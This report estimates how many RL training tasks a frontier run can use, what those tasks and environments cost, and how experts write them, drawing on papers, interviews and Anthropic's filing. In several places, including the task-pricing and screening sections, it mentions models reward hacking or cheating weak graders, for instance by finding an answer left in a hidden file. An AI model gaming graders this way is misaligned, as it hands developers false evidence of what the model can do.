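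The benefit of selecting problems during training can also be temporary. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) prioritized problems that the model solved about half the time and reused them in later batches. Accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks at first rose faster than with ordinary training, but then it levelled off and ordinary training caught up. The researchers attribute the plateau to settings that reused problems too aggressively.

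A model may have nothing useful left to learn from a task even if it still solves it on only some attempts. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a set of mathematics problems for 20 passes. During the first five passes, it improved on both the training problems and a separate test. After that, its success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while its test score stayed at around 72%. The model still failed almost a quarter of its attempts at the training problems, so it must have been solving many of them only some of the time, but it was improving only on those problems. The experiment does not show that new problems would have helped, because a model of that size may have been close to its limit.

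Evidence on agents is thinner and less encouraging. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) trained an agent by RL on 363 tasks and found that a second pass over them brought no improvement and a third made the agent worse. The agent had already been fine-tuned on 3,000 traces from the same tasks, about eight per task, so even the first RL pass reused tasks. The paper suggests overfitting as the cause, but an overfitted agent should score better on its training tasks, and this agent's training reward fell in the second pass. Unstable training would explain the results at least as well.

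In the most extreme case, researchers in 2025 trained Qwen models with RL on a single example and got surprisingly good results in mathematics. In other experiments that year, models from the same family also improved with "spurious" rewards, which did not depend on whether the answer was right. If a model improves without a meaningful grader, the training is probably bringing out behavior it learned in pre-training, and one example may be enough for that. These results don't show that one task can teach a skill the model lacks.

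*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a fairer test that uses several families of models and randomly sampled sets of 8 to 2,048 problems. The test separates the improvement a model makes before its training reward reaches its maximum from the improvement a larger dataset can add. With eight problems, some models reached the maximum reward in fewer than 100 updates, so how long a small set lasts depends on the model as well as the problems.

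Developers can reasonably plan on five to 25 passes for mathematics, though those who care about performance beyond the training set should stay closer to five. For long agent tasks, nobody has published enough evidence to justify assuming more than a few passes.

### From a computing budget to a number of tasks

These quantities combine into a rough formula for the number of tasks that a run can use:

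tasks = RL budget / (rollouts per pass × passes × cost per rollout)

The best-known figures for the compute cost per task come from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025) by Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, who work at Mechanize, a company that builds and sells RL environments. They assumed that a rollout uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, so it costs $7.50, and that a group of 64 rollouts costs $480 per task. They then multiplied by five, because developers use the same task several times, to get $2,400.

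Dividing a hypothetical $1 billion budget by $2,400 per task gives about 417,000 tasks. The five uses of each task in the Mechanize estimate are spread over research runs and the final production run, so that figure applies if the $1 billion covers all of those runs, or if a single run makes five passes. A single $1 billion run that uses each task once would need about 2.1 million tasks.

| Rollouts per pass | Passes | Cost per rollout | Compute per task | Tasks for $1 billion |
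|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | $7.50 | $480 | 2.1 million |
| 64 | 5 | $7.50 | $2,400 | 417,000 |
| 64 | 25 | $7.50 | $12,000 | 83,000 |
| 16 | 5 | $7.50 | $600 | 1.7 million |
| 64 | 5 | $1.50 (100,000 tokens) | $480 | 2.1 million |
| 64 | 5 | $15 (1 million tokens) | $4,800 | 208,000 |

Each assumption is open to question. The length of 500,000 tokens was a forecast. Erdil and colleagues estimated that typical frontier rollouts were around 100,000 tokens long in August 2025 and extended Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth a year. The price of $15 was what xAI charged customers for Grok 4 output. Erdil and colleagues treat it as the true cost because a developer could sell the same computing time to customers. If the price includes a large profit margin and the developer has no buyer for the extra capacity, the real cost is lower and the same budget pays for more rollouts.

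The group size of 64, which they attribute to the training of DeepSeek-R1, is also high compared with other published work. Khatri and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both normally used 16, and the agent trained on 363 tasks used eight. Smaller groups let the same budget cover more tasks, but make it less likely that the model learns anything from hard ones. With 16 rollouts, a task needs a pass rate of nearly 8% to have the same chance of producing both passes and failures as a task with a 2% pass rate has with 64.

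Ryan Greenblatt estimated a lower cost in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a post responding to the argument that better environments will soon make AI progress much faster. He guessed that a developer would run 100 to 1,000 rollouts on a hard software task at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 per task. A reader objected in a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works, that this was 10 or 100 times too low. The reader imagined about 100 training steps of about 100 rollouts each, or 10,000 in total.

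The less it costs to train on each task, the more tasks a run needs to use a given budget. On Greenblatt's figures, $1 billion would pay for training on between one million and 100 million tasks. At 10,000 rollouts per task and his cost per rollout, the range falls to between 100,000 and one million. But using 10,000 seems to confuse the rollouts for one task with those for a whole environment, which contains many tasks. A training step normally spreads its rollouts over many tasks. At 64 rollouts per visit, a run would have to visit a single task about 156 times to reach 10,000, well beyond the 100 visits at which Tan and colleagues saw overfitting.

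The formula also counts only the tasks that the model can learn from. If half of a delivery is too easy, impossible or badly graded, the developer has to order twice as many. The formula assumes that the developer can freely choose the number of passes over the tasks, but in practice a task leaves the pool as soon as its pass rate gets too high. Training on one task can raise the pass rate on similar ones, so a batch of near-duplicates may become too easy at about the same time.

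### What happens as the budget grows

If nothing else changes, a run with ten times the budget needs ten times as many tasks. Khatri and colleagues report that the computing power used for RL grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. But rollouts have also been getting longer. If the budget grows tenfold while rollouts become five times as long at the same price per token, the number of tasks only doubles. If the price per token also falls to a fifth, each rollout costs the same as before and the number of tasks grows tenfold.

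The number of rollouts per task may also grow. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) divides the computing power for sampling into three factors: problems per batch, rollouts per problem and training steps. The best number of rollouts per problem increased with the budget and then levelled off, so at first part of a larger budget goes into more rollouts on each task. After that, a developer can only add tasks, make more passes over them or use longer ones.

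A simple count of tasks misses much of the growth in demand, since a five-minute algebra problem and a week-long software project each count as one. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) instead measured tasks by how long a person would need to do them. They started from DeepSeek-R1, which they say trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, those problems would take a person 50,000 hours, or about six years without a break. The model's RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). Bringing RL up to the scale of pre-training a frontier model would take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times as much. With the same group sizes and number of passes, such a run would need about 6,000 years of tasks, and Barnett and colleagues regard 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude.

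The 6,000 years in this estimate assume work 24 hours a day, so they equal about 26,000 years of ordinary employment at 2,000 working hours a year. They measure how long people would take to do the tasks, which may be very different from how long it takes to make them. A task made from a bug fix in a public repository uses work that is already done, while an engineer might take much longer to build a task with a new simulated application than to solve it. The estimate is equivalent to some 600 million five-minute problems or about six million eight-hour projects.

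The weakest part of the estimate is the extrapolation from DeepSeek-R1 to a run a thousand times larger. If a future developer makes five times as many passes, or uses groups five times as large, the estimate falls from 6,000 years to 1,200. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they have little data on this. They argue that nobody could create so many tasks one at a time, and propose having models rebuild existing software and grading the results against the original program.

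Mechanize has a commercial interest in both of its estimates, since one implies that developers need an enormous number of tasks and the other implies that they should pay a lot for each. That does not make the arithmetic wrong, and Mechanize states its assumptions clearly enough in both posts for readers to substitute their own. But few independent estimates are available for comparison, and frontier developers do not publish how many tasks they use or how often they repeat them.

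### How much can a model learn from each rollout?

These calculations all assume that a larger RL run is worth the money. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, questions this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. His argument is about information, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

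In pre-training, the model predicts a token and then receives the correct one. Each correct token can provide up to 16 bits of information early in training and, by Ord's estimate, about three bits once the model predicts well. In RL with pass-or-fail grading, the model writes a whole rollout and receives only a pass or a fail, which is at most one bit. A long piece of reasoning might take 10,000 tokens, and a difficult agent task more than a million. Ord concludes that RL gives the model between a thousand and a million times less information for the same amount of computation.

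A rollout provides a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. At a 2% pass rate, the average is about 0.14 bits. A group of 64 rollouts at 500,000 tokens each would yield about nine bits from 32 million tokens of output, while pre-training on the same number of tokens could provide nearly 100 million bits. By this measure, the tasks with the lowest pass rates that developers accept are the least informative, although the model has the most room to improve on them.

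Ord raises several objections to his own argument. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and models may fall far short of them in either kind of training. A grader that gives partial credit can provide more than one bit. Some information is also more valuable than other information, since whether an attempt succeeded almost always matters to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty internet comment rarely matters.

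Evidence on how RL changes a model strengthens that last objection. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers per question from a Qwen model before and after RL, and grouped the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Picking one of three strategies takes fewer than two bits, so a small amount of information can make a large difference if pre-training has already taught the model to carry them out. About 13% of the answers after RL used a strategy that did not appear in the earlier 16, but some of these strategies may have been rare before RL rather than new. The objection is weaker for skills the model lacks, since RL then has no existing strategies to select from.

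The second, empirical part of the case comes from Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), which compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in the computing power used to answer each question raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. A later chart covering o1 and o3 showed a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, close to the same slope.

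Early increases in RL added little to the total cost of training because RL started as a tiny part of it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once RL uses as much computing power as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones by almost ten. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from cheap RL scaling.

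Ord's evidence is limited because his training curves come from one company and one mathematics contest, and the models he compares, up to GPT-5, are no longer current. Longer rollouts may also explain part of the poor return on computing power. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, a hundredfold increase in computing power allows only ten times as many steps. Better methods can also change the relationship between computing power and performance, as Khatri and colleagues showed with a larger model and more precise arithmetic. Continued log-linear progress would not refute Ord, however, because each further gain of the same size on a log-linear curve requires multiplying computing power by the same factor.

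How much computing power must grow for each improvement matters as much to the supply of tasks as the size of any one budget. If each additional 15 points on a benchmark takes ten times the RL computing power, a developer who used 417,000 tasks for the last improvement would need about four million for the next and 40 million for the one after. Longer tasks and more passes over the same tasks can reduce those numbers, but the evidence on reuse suggests that extra passes can offset only a small part of a hundredfold increase.

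## What does the data cost, and is the cost rising?

If a $1 billion RL run can use several hundred thousand tasks, the price of a task determines whether data is a minor expense or nearly doubles the cost of the run. Most of these prices are private, so outsiders rely on interviews, analysts' estimates, the revenue of companies that sell data and, since October 2026, the accounts that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public.

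### What developers pay for tasks and environments

The prices below date from around the start of 2026.

| Item | Price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 | Several people interviewed by Barber and Denain |
| One very complex software task | Up to $20,000, rarely | A founder in the same interviews |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One person interviewed by Barber and Denain |
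| A supplier's contract | $300,000 to $500,000, or $1 million and more a quarter | A neolab researcher and a founder, respectively |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price | Two founders, independently |

Building a copy of an application is expensive, but a developer can spread the cost over many tasks. One copy of Excel might support hundreds. With 300 tasks, a $20,000 copy adds about $67 to the cost of each, and a $300,000 copy adds $1,000. Coding tasks more often each have their own environment, but setting up an old version of a repository is relatively cheap.

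Copies of websites also last longer than tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that suppliers hire overseas developers to copy sites such as DoorDash, and that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies for ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users. At $20,000 each, 500 copies would cost only $10 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. Google has less need to buy copies of office software because it already owns Docs, Sheets and Drive.

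Much of the price of a task is labour. Professionals in the field design the task, write the expected solution and specify what the grader should reward, and some also grade the model's attempts. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, the price of a $200 task would cover at most two hours of this work and that of a $2,000 task at most 20, with nothing left for software, checking or the seller's profit. A founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader resistant to reward hacking. Two hours is little time for that, unless the seller can use the same kind of grader for many tasks.

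Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much, which is about what one would expect, since a supplier that sells to only one developer gives up perhaps three or four other sales. Barber and Denain don't specify whether the usual range of $200 to $2,000 per task refers to exclusive or non-exclusive deals, so exclusivity could explain much of the tenfold spread, even if the tasks were equally hard to make.

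### Is data getting more expensive, or just harder to make?

The table gives each price at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether prices are rising. That would require tracking the price of the same item over time, such as a task of fixed difficulty in one kind of software, checked to the same standard.

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang write that the cost of human labour for data has been rising consistently. But the figures they present are the revenues of data companies, which also rise when the companies sell more at the same price. The average price of a task can also mislead. If a developer buys 1,000 simple bug fixes at $300 each in one year and 1,000 office projects at $2,000 each in the next, the average price rises almost sevenfold, even if the price of a simple bug fix hasn't changed.

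A developer still has to pay the higher average, because a model that has mastered simple bug fixes learns nothing more from them. The price of a simple task could fall by half while the price of the cheapest task the model can still learn from rises from $300 to $2,000. Demand seems to be moving towards more elaborate work. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments used to contain little more than a repository and its tests, but now increasingly imitate an engineer's workplace, with an issue tracker and a code editor. Another expected tasks to involve several browser tabs and many dependent steps.

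Competition puts downward pressure on prices. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 startups selling environments, almost all with fewer than 20 employees. They believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen suppliers and wants many of them so that environments become a commodity. The market also attracts investors, whose money lets suppliers charge less. OpenAI is building its own team to collect human data, which would save it the suppliers' profit margins, and Chinese venture capital firms are trying to set up local suppliers that charge less than Western ones. This evidence concerns what buyers and investors want and doesn't include any record of prices falling.

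Managing the experts and checking what they deliver is hard to do cheaply, and sellers struggle to do more of it without losing quality. If this work takes up a growing share of each task, prices could rise even with more suppliers. So it is reasonable to believe that useful tasks have become more expensive, but there is no good measure of how much, or of whether the price of an unchanged task has risen at all.

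### How much do data companies sell?

Data companies' revenue gives a rough idea of total spending, but many of the published figures are run rates, which scale revenue from a short recent period up to a full year. Anthropic, for example, multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

In a fast-growing company, the run rate can be far higher than the revenue of the past year. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Multiplying by four gives a run rate of $68 billion a year, but the company's revenue for the 12 months to September was only about $35 billion.

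The gap between run rate and annual revenue can be even wider for a young data company. Mercor, which finds professionals to write and grade training tasks, is reportedly the fastest company ever to grow from $1 million to $100 million in annual recurring revenue, a kind of run rate. If a company's run rate grew that much in 12 months at a steady percentage rate, its revenue for the year would be about $21 million. Counting $100 million as that year's spending on its services would overstate its sales almost fivefold.

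This may also explain the conflicting revenue figures for Scale AI, once one of the largest suppliers. Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg report that put its 2024 revenue at about $870 million and its expected 2025 revenue at $2 billion. Kourabi and Patel put its 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion. Both 2024 figures could be right only if the higher one is a run rate from the end of the year and Scale's monthly sales nearly tripled that year. The estimates for this one company differ by more than $500 million, so any total for the industry must be uncertain too.

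Adding Scale's 2024 sales to its competitors' later sales would also be a mistake, because it would count the same customers' spending twice. Several developers mostly stopped buying from Scale after Meta absorbed much of it in 2025, because they did not want Meta to see which data they needed most. Some of that demand presumably moved to Surge, which Kourabi and Patel believed was selling at a run rate of close to $1 billion in January 2026.

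Even within a single year, sellers' combined revenue can exceed what developers paid, because some sellers pay others for part of the work. Software engineers usually build an environment, while professionals in the relevant field write its tasks. If a developer pays a start-up $1 million for accounting tasks, and the start-up pays $400,000 of this to a firm that supplies accountants, the two sellers report $1.4 million in combined revenue.

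Reported revenue also depends on such a firm's accounting method. If it charges $100 for an hour of an accountant's time and pays the accountant $70, it might report the full $100 as revenue or only the $30 it keeps. The $100 is the better measure of what the data costs a developer, since the $30 is closer to what the firm earns.

Non-exclusive sales also make total revenue overstate the amount of distinct data. If a start-up sells the same tasks to four developers, all four pay, but only one set of tasks exists. Total revenue also leaves out the salaries of in-house teams. xAI has relied on such teams from the start, and one founder said they were taking over substantially more of the work.

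The start-ups' contracts allow a separate estimate of the market for environments. Kourabi and Patel say most of the start-ups have one to three customers. If 35 companies each had one customer paying $400,000 a quarter, their combined sales would be $56 million a year. If they each had three customers, each paying $1 million a quarter, combined sales would be $420 million a year. Contracts well above $1 million would raise the total, but nothing suggests that most companies of fewer than 20 people had several such contracts.

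Developers were probably spending a few billion dollars a year on human data and environments at the start of 2026. This estimate includes about $1 billion for Surge, perhaps hundreds of millions for the environment start-ups, and further spending on Mercor, other suppliers and in-house teams. It could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

In September 2025, *The Information* reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Anthropic's actual spending may have differed. The amount discussed is more than twice the higher estimate for the start-ups' sales, so Anthropic may have expected the market to grow quickly or included environments from larger data firms.

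Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers than Anthropic but spends more on data because it develops more products in parallel. They give no figure. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly twice as much as in 2025. Even if OpenAI spent $2 billion on data, that would be about a tenth of the projected computing spending.

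Much better figures for computing costs became available on 26 October 2026 in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with the US financial regulator before offering shares to the public. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, $2.38 billion of that went to serving paying customers, and an estimated $5.93 billion or more went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. If Anthropic spread $1 billion for environments evenly over a year, six months of that spending would equal about 8% of the $5.93 billion. The share would have looked larger when the company discussed the plan, since $1 billion was about 14% of the $7.3 billion Anthropic spent on all computing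 in 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Computing costs then rose sharply. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives a total of $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which leaves almost $9.9 billion for the third quarter. About $5 billion of that, or five times Anthropic's reported annual budget for environments, went to computing power bought at short notice to cover a shortage of chips. Anthropic says this costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

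Anthropic's accounts give only a loose upper limit on its spending on data. The company had $34.5 billion in operating expenses over the nine months, including $15.7 billion for things other than computing. That $15.7 billion includes any data the company bought, but also salaries, marketing, the share of sales that goes to partners, and $2 billion in third-quarter charges for a donation programme.

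Anthropic also states in the filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". This statement is mainly about customers, so it does not settle whether chips or data hold the company back. Anthropic treats its computing power as one pool for training, research and serving customers, and does not disclose how it divides the pool. More customer demand leaves fewer chips for training, whether or not researchers have enough good tasks. In its list of risks, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the company also warns that without adequate computing power it may be unable to train competitive models. A developer can be short of both chips and good tasks, but the filing is strong evidence only for the shortage of chips.

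Money does not seem to be the constraint. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It would raise about $59 billion more from the shares it is selling, at the middle of the price range in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It could increase a $1 billion environment budget severalfold if it could find enough good environments to buy. But it has also promised to spend about $895 billion on computing and other infrastructure over many years, so the cash is not all spare.

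The filing also lists copyright disputes over how developers train their models as a risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A developer that loses such a dispute could have to pay for text it had treated as free, and that cost would not appear in any supplier's revenue.

The other risk is that customers break the company's terms of service. Anthropic estimates that such customers provided 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, which says they probably include other AI developers training models on Claude's answers. For the first nine months, that share would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. It is unclear how much of this was for distillation, since customers can break the terms in other ways. If half of it was, Anthropic's rivals spent about as much on Claude's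 outputs in nine months as Surge was selling in a year. In that case, the revenue of companies that sell human data would leave out a large part of what developers pay for training data.

### Does human data cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang estimate that human data cost 3.1 times as much as computing power in 2024. Barber and Denain expect spending on computing to far exceed spending on environments. The two claims are compatible because the first is about human data and the second is about environments.

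Zhu and Kang added up the revenue of data companies, including Scale AI, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. They did the same for the computing cost of training leading models released that year, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B. They counted only each model's final training run, leaving out the research before it and the cost of building data centres.

These final runs were quite cheap by the companies' standards. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". Data companies' revenue also comes from data for experiments, for models that developers never released and for customers who trained none of the models on the list. Comparing that revenue with the cost of the final runs therefore exaggerates the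 relative cost of data.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much computing the final runs leave out. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed what they spent on computing for research and development when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the models that each company released, allowing for a delay of one quarter between spending and release:

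cost = operations / (peak speed of the chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

"Operations" is the number of calculations in the training run, and utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that training achieves. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The assumed price is $1.50 to $3 an hour. The assumed utilisation is 15% to 35% for most training and lower for RL, because generating rollouts uses chips less efficiently.

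Final training runs took an estimated 12.3% of Z.ai's research computing budget and 22.6% of MiniMax's. An earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI was 9.6%, or roughly $500 million of the $5 billion the company spent on research computing in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The estimates are uncertain, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without one video model. But in all three cases, most of the spending was outside the final runs.

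If data cost 3.1 times as much as the final runs (Zhu and Kang's ratio), and the final runs were 9.6% of research computing, then data cost roughly 30% as much as research computing (3.1 × 0.096).

| Developer whose share is used | Final runs as a share of research computing | Data relative to final runs | Data relative to all research computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 310% | 30% |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 310% | 38% |
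| MiniMax | 22.6% | 310% | 70% |

The last column is probably too high, because the ratio still compares the sales of a whole industry with a short list of models. Scale AI's 2024 revenue from all its customers was between 17% and 28% of what OpenAI alone spent on research computing that year, depending on which revenue figure is right.

Both sides of the disagreement studied MiniMax, so their figures can be compared directly. Zhu and Kang note that training its M1 model cost about $500,000 in computing and used about 140,000 RL samples. They assume that a person could have labelled each sample for $100, for a total of $14 million, or 28 times the computing cost of that training run. That hypothetical $14 million is only about a tenth of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research computing in the year Denain and Wu examined.

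The price of $100 per sample is an assumption, and the comparison depends heavily on it. Data for M1 would have cost less than the computing if each sample had cost under $3.57, which is plausible where a developer takes problems and answers from existing collections. Zhu and Kang's other example is SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries. Training it on 600 examples cost $360, and they value those examples at $60,000, so the break-even price is 60 cents per example. They note that data would still cost more than computing in both cases at $10 per sample. Many existing problems, however, are free.

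Zhu and Kang's estimate of growth is less reliable. They report that spending on data rose 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while the cost of final runs rose only 1.3-fold, and attribute most of the difference to Mercor. But total spending cannot have grown that fast if it includes Scale AI, which had at least $870 million in revenue in 2024. Even if all sellers together took in $2 billion that year, 88-fold growth would mean the whole industry took in just $23 million in 2023. The figure looks more like an average of the companies' growth rates, inflated by a newcomer that started from almost nothing. Zhu and Kang don't expect such rates to continue.

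Barber and Denain's comparison mixes two companies, setting Anthropic's possible spending on environments against OpenAI's spending on research computing. They acknowledge that Anthropic is the smaller company. Anthropic's filing now allows a comparison within one company, and the result of about 8% supports their conclusion. However, that figure covers only environments, and Anthropic presumably also pays for demonstrations and expert judgements.

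For a frontier developer, it is better to compare data costs with spending on research computing, because the developer has to pay for the experiments that show which methods work. A company that follows the frontier can skip some of those experiments, and Denain and Wu point out that it could reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost. Zhu and Kang's comparison of data costs with the cost of the final training run fits such a company better, and human data could well be its largest expense. It also has a strong reason to avoid that expense by training on a competitor's outputs. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose.

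### What tasks would cost for a $1 billion run

Mechanize estimated that each task takes $2,400 in computing, assuming 64 rollouts and five passes. At that rate, a $1 billion computing budget would cover about 417,000 tasks. Those tasks would cost $83 million at $200 each or $834 million at $2,000 each, adding between 8% and 83% to the cost of the run. At $20,000 each, which is a rare price, they would cost $8.3 billion.

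The number of passes matters as much as the price:

| Passes | Tasks for $1 billion | Cost at $200 each | Cost at $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million | $420 million | $4.2 billion |
| 5 | 417,000 | $83 million | $834 million |
| 25 | 83,000 | $17 million | $166 million |

Developers can reuse mathematics problems many times, so data for mathematics is a modest cost on top of computing. Long agent tasks are a greater concern because they tend to cost more, and the evidence that models can keep learning from repeated passes over the same tasks is weakest for them. If a developer could use each $2,000 task only once, it would spend four times as much on tasks as on computing.

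Copied applications could add to the cost if the task prices don't already include them. At 300 tasks per application, 417,000 tasks would need about 1,400 copied applications, which would cost $28 million at $20,000 each or $420 million at $300,000 each. Suppliers often sell environments and tasks together, so adding the full amount would count part of the cost twice.

Buying the cheapest tasks does not necessarily save money. Suppose half of the $200 tasks are faulty, compared with a tenth of the $2,000 tasks, and the developer spends the full $2,400 in computing on each task before finding out whether it is faulty. Each sound task then costs $5,200 from the cheap supplier ($2,600 / 0.5) and about $4,900 from the expensive one ($4,400 / 0.9). This is the reasoning behind Mechanize's warning that cheap tasks waste compute.

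The result changes if the developer can recognise a faulty task after a single group of 64 rollouts, which costs $480. Each sound task then costs about $3,300 from the cheap supplier and $4,700 from the expensive one. Early screening works for tasks that are impossible or far too easy, because all the rollouts get the same score. It is less likely to catch a weak grader, because a group where some rollouts cheat successfully and others fail looks just like a group with a useful mix of results. Paying more for a task therefore makes most sense where grader mistakes are hard to see.

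Longer tasks raise the costs of both data and computing. If a $20,000 software project needs rollouts of five million tokens instead of 500,000, the computing cost per task rises from $2,400 to $24,000 at the same price per token. The project then adds 83% to the computing cost, the same percentage as a $2,000 task with 500,000-token rollouts. But if the price per token falls while experts charge the same, data takes up a growing share of the budget, even though no task has become more expensive to make.

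## Are experts scarce, or is it hard to get good work from them?

Most of a task's price pays for people's time, so the supply of good tasks depends on how many qualified people will do the work and how much of their work is usable for training. Qualified people are scarce in a few fields, but in most, suppliers seem to find enough of them and struggle instead to turn their work into tasks with a sound grader.

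### How experts make a task

Suppose a supplier hires an accountant to write a task in which the model must find out why a company's ledger and bank statement differ by $4,310.

Recruiting alone can take days. Candidates at Mercor have a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, and some roles also require written exercises, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes in *I Work in Hollywood* that she filled out 10 applications and did 20 hours of unpaid tests before her first contract in September 2025.

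The accountant then invents the ledger and the statement, hides the cause of the difference (say, an invoice entered twice) and writes the instruction. The slowest part is often writing the rubric, the list of criteria a grader uses to score the answer. Rubric writers told The Verge that refining a rubric often takes 10 hours or more (*Feeding the machine*, 2025). In an example the article takes from an OpenAI medical benchmark, an answer to a question about an unresponsive neighbour earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. The accountant's rubric might give credit for finding the duplicate invoice, correcting the right account and leaving every other entry alone.

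Some projects build a fictional workplace before writing any tasks. *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers, many of them at Mercor. It describes teams who role-play a company and write a hundred or more documents for it, such as the papers of a mining firm considering data centres. A second team uses the documents to write "stumpers", which are requests that the current model fails, along with rubrics and ideal answers.

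A second accountant then checks the task by doing it without seeing the answer. If the two disagree, the instruction may be ambiguous or the official answer wrong. Trial rollouts show whether the model succeeds sometimes but not always. Someone also has to look for ways the model could cheat, for instance by reading the successful rollouts. The model may have found the answer in a hidden sheet that the author forgot to delete.

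A repair can make a task fail a check it had already passed. A clearer instruction may make the task too easy, and a stricter rubric may fail the answer that the second accountant gave. Some drafts therefore need repeated repairs, and some never pass every check. If, hypothetically, a draft takes 15 hours and each of three checks passes 70% of drafts, only 34% pass all three, and each finished task takes about 44 hours of writing, including the time spent on failed drafts. At $100 an hour, that is $4,400, more than twice the top of the usual price range. Suppliers that charge $2,000 or less must be repairing most failed drafts, working faster, paying less or checking less.

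### How many experts are there?

Companies that sell expert work claim to have large numbers of experts. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that more than five million experts in its network are "getting paid" to train models. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates. But according to *You Could Be Next*, Mercor also says that only about 30,000 people work on its platform in a given week. Even that figure may be too high, since Kommersant, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Mercor hired about 30,000 contractors in all of 2025.

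Mercor's payments to contractors can be used to check these claims. The Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026), relaying a report by *The Information*, says that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and that about two-thirds of its revenue goes to contractors. That is roughly $409 million, or $2.3 million a day, consistent with the Bloomberg figure of more than $2 million a day cited in Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*. Split among five million people, it would be $82 each for six months, so most of the network must earn little or nothing. Split among 30,000, it would be about $525 a week each, or roughly five hours' work at $100 an hour or ten at $50. At those rates, Mercor paid for perhaps four to eight million hours in total, the work of 4,000 to 8,000 full-time workers over the six months.

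The overall number of experts does not look like the limit. People in the data industry told The Verge that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a training run. At 10 hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, at most a quarter of what Mercor alone paid for in six months. A $1 billion run that used 417,000 tasks, each requiring 20 hours of work, would need 8.3 million hours, about as many as Mercor's contractors already work in a year.

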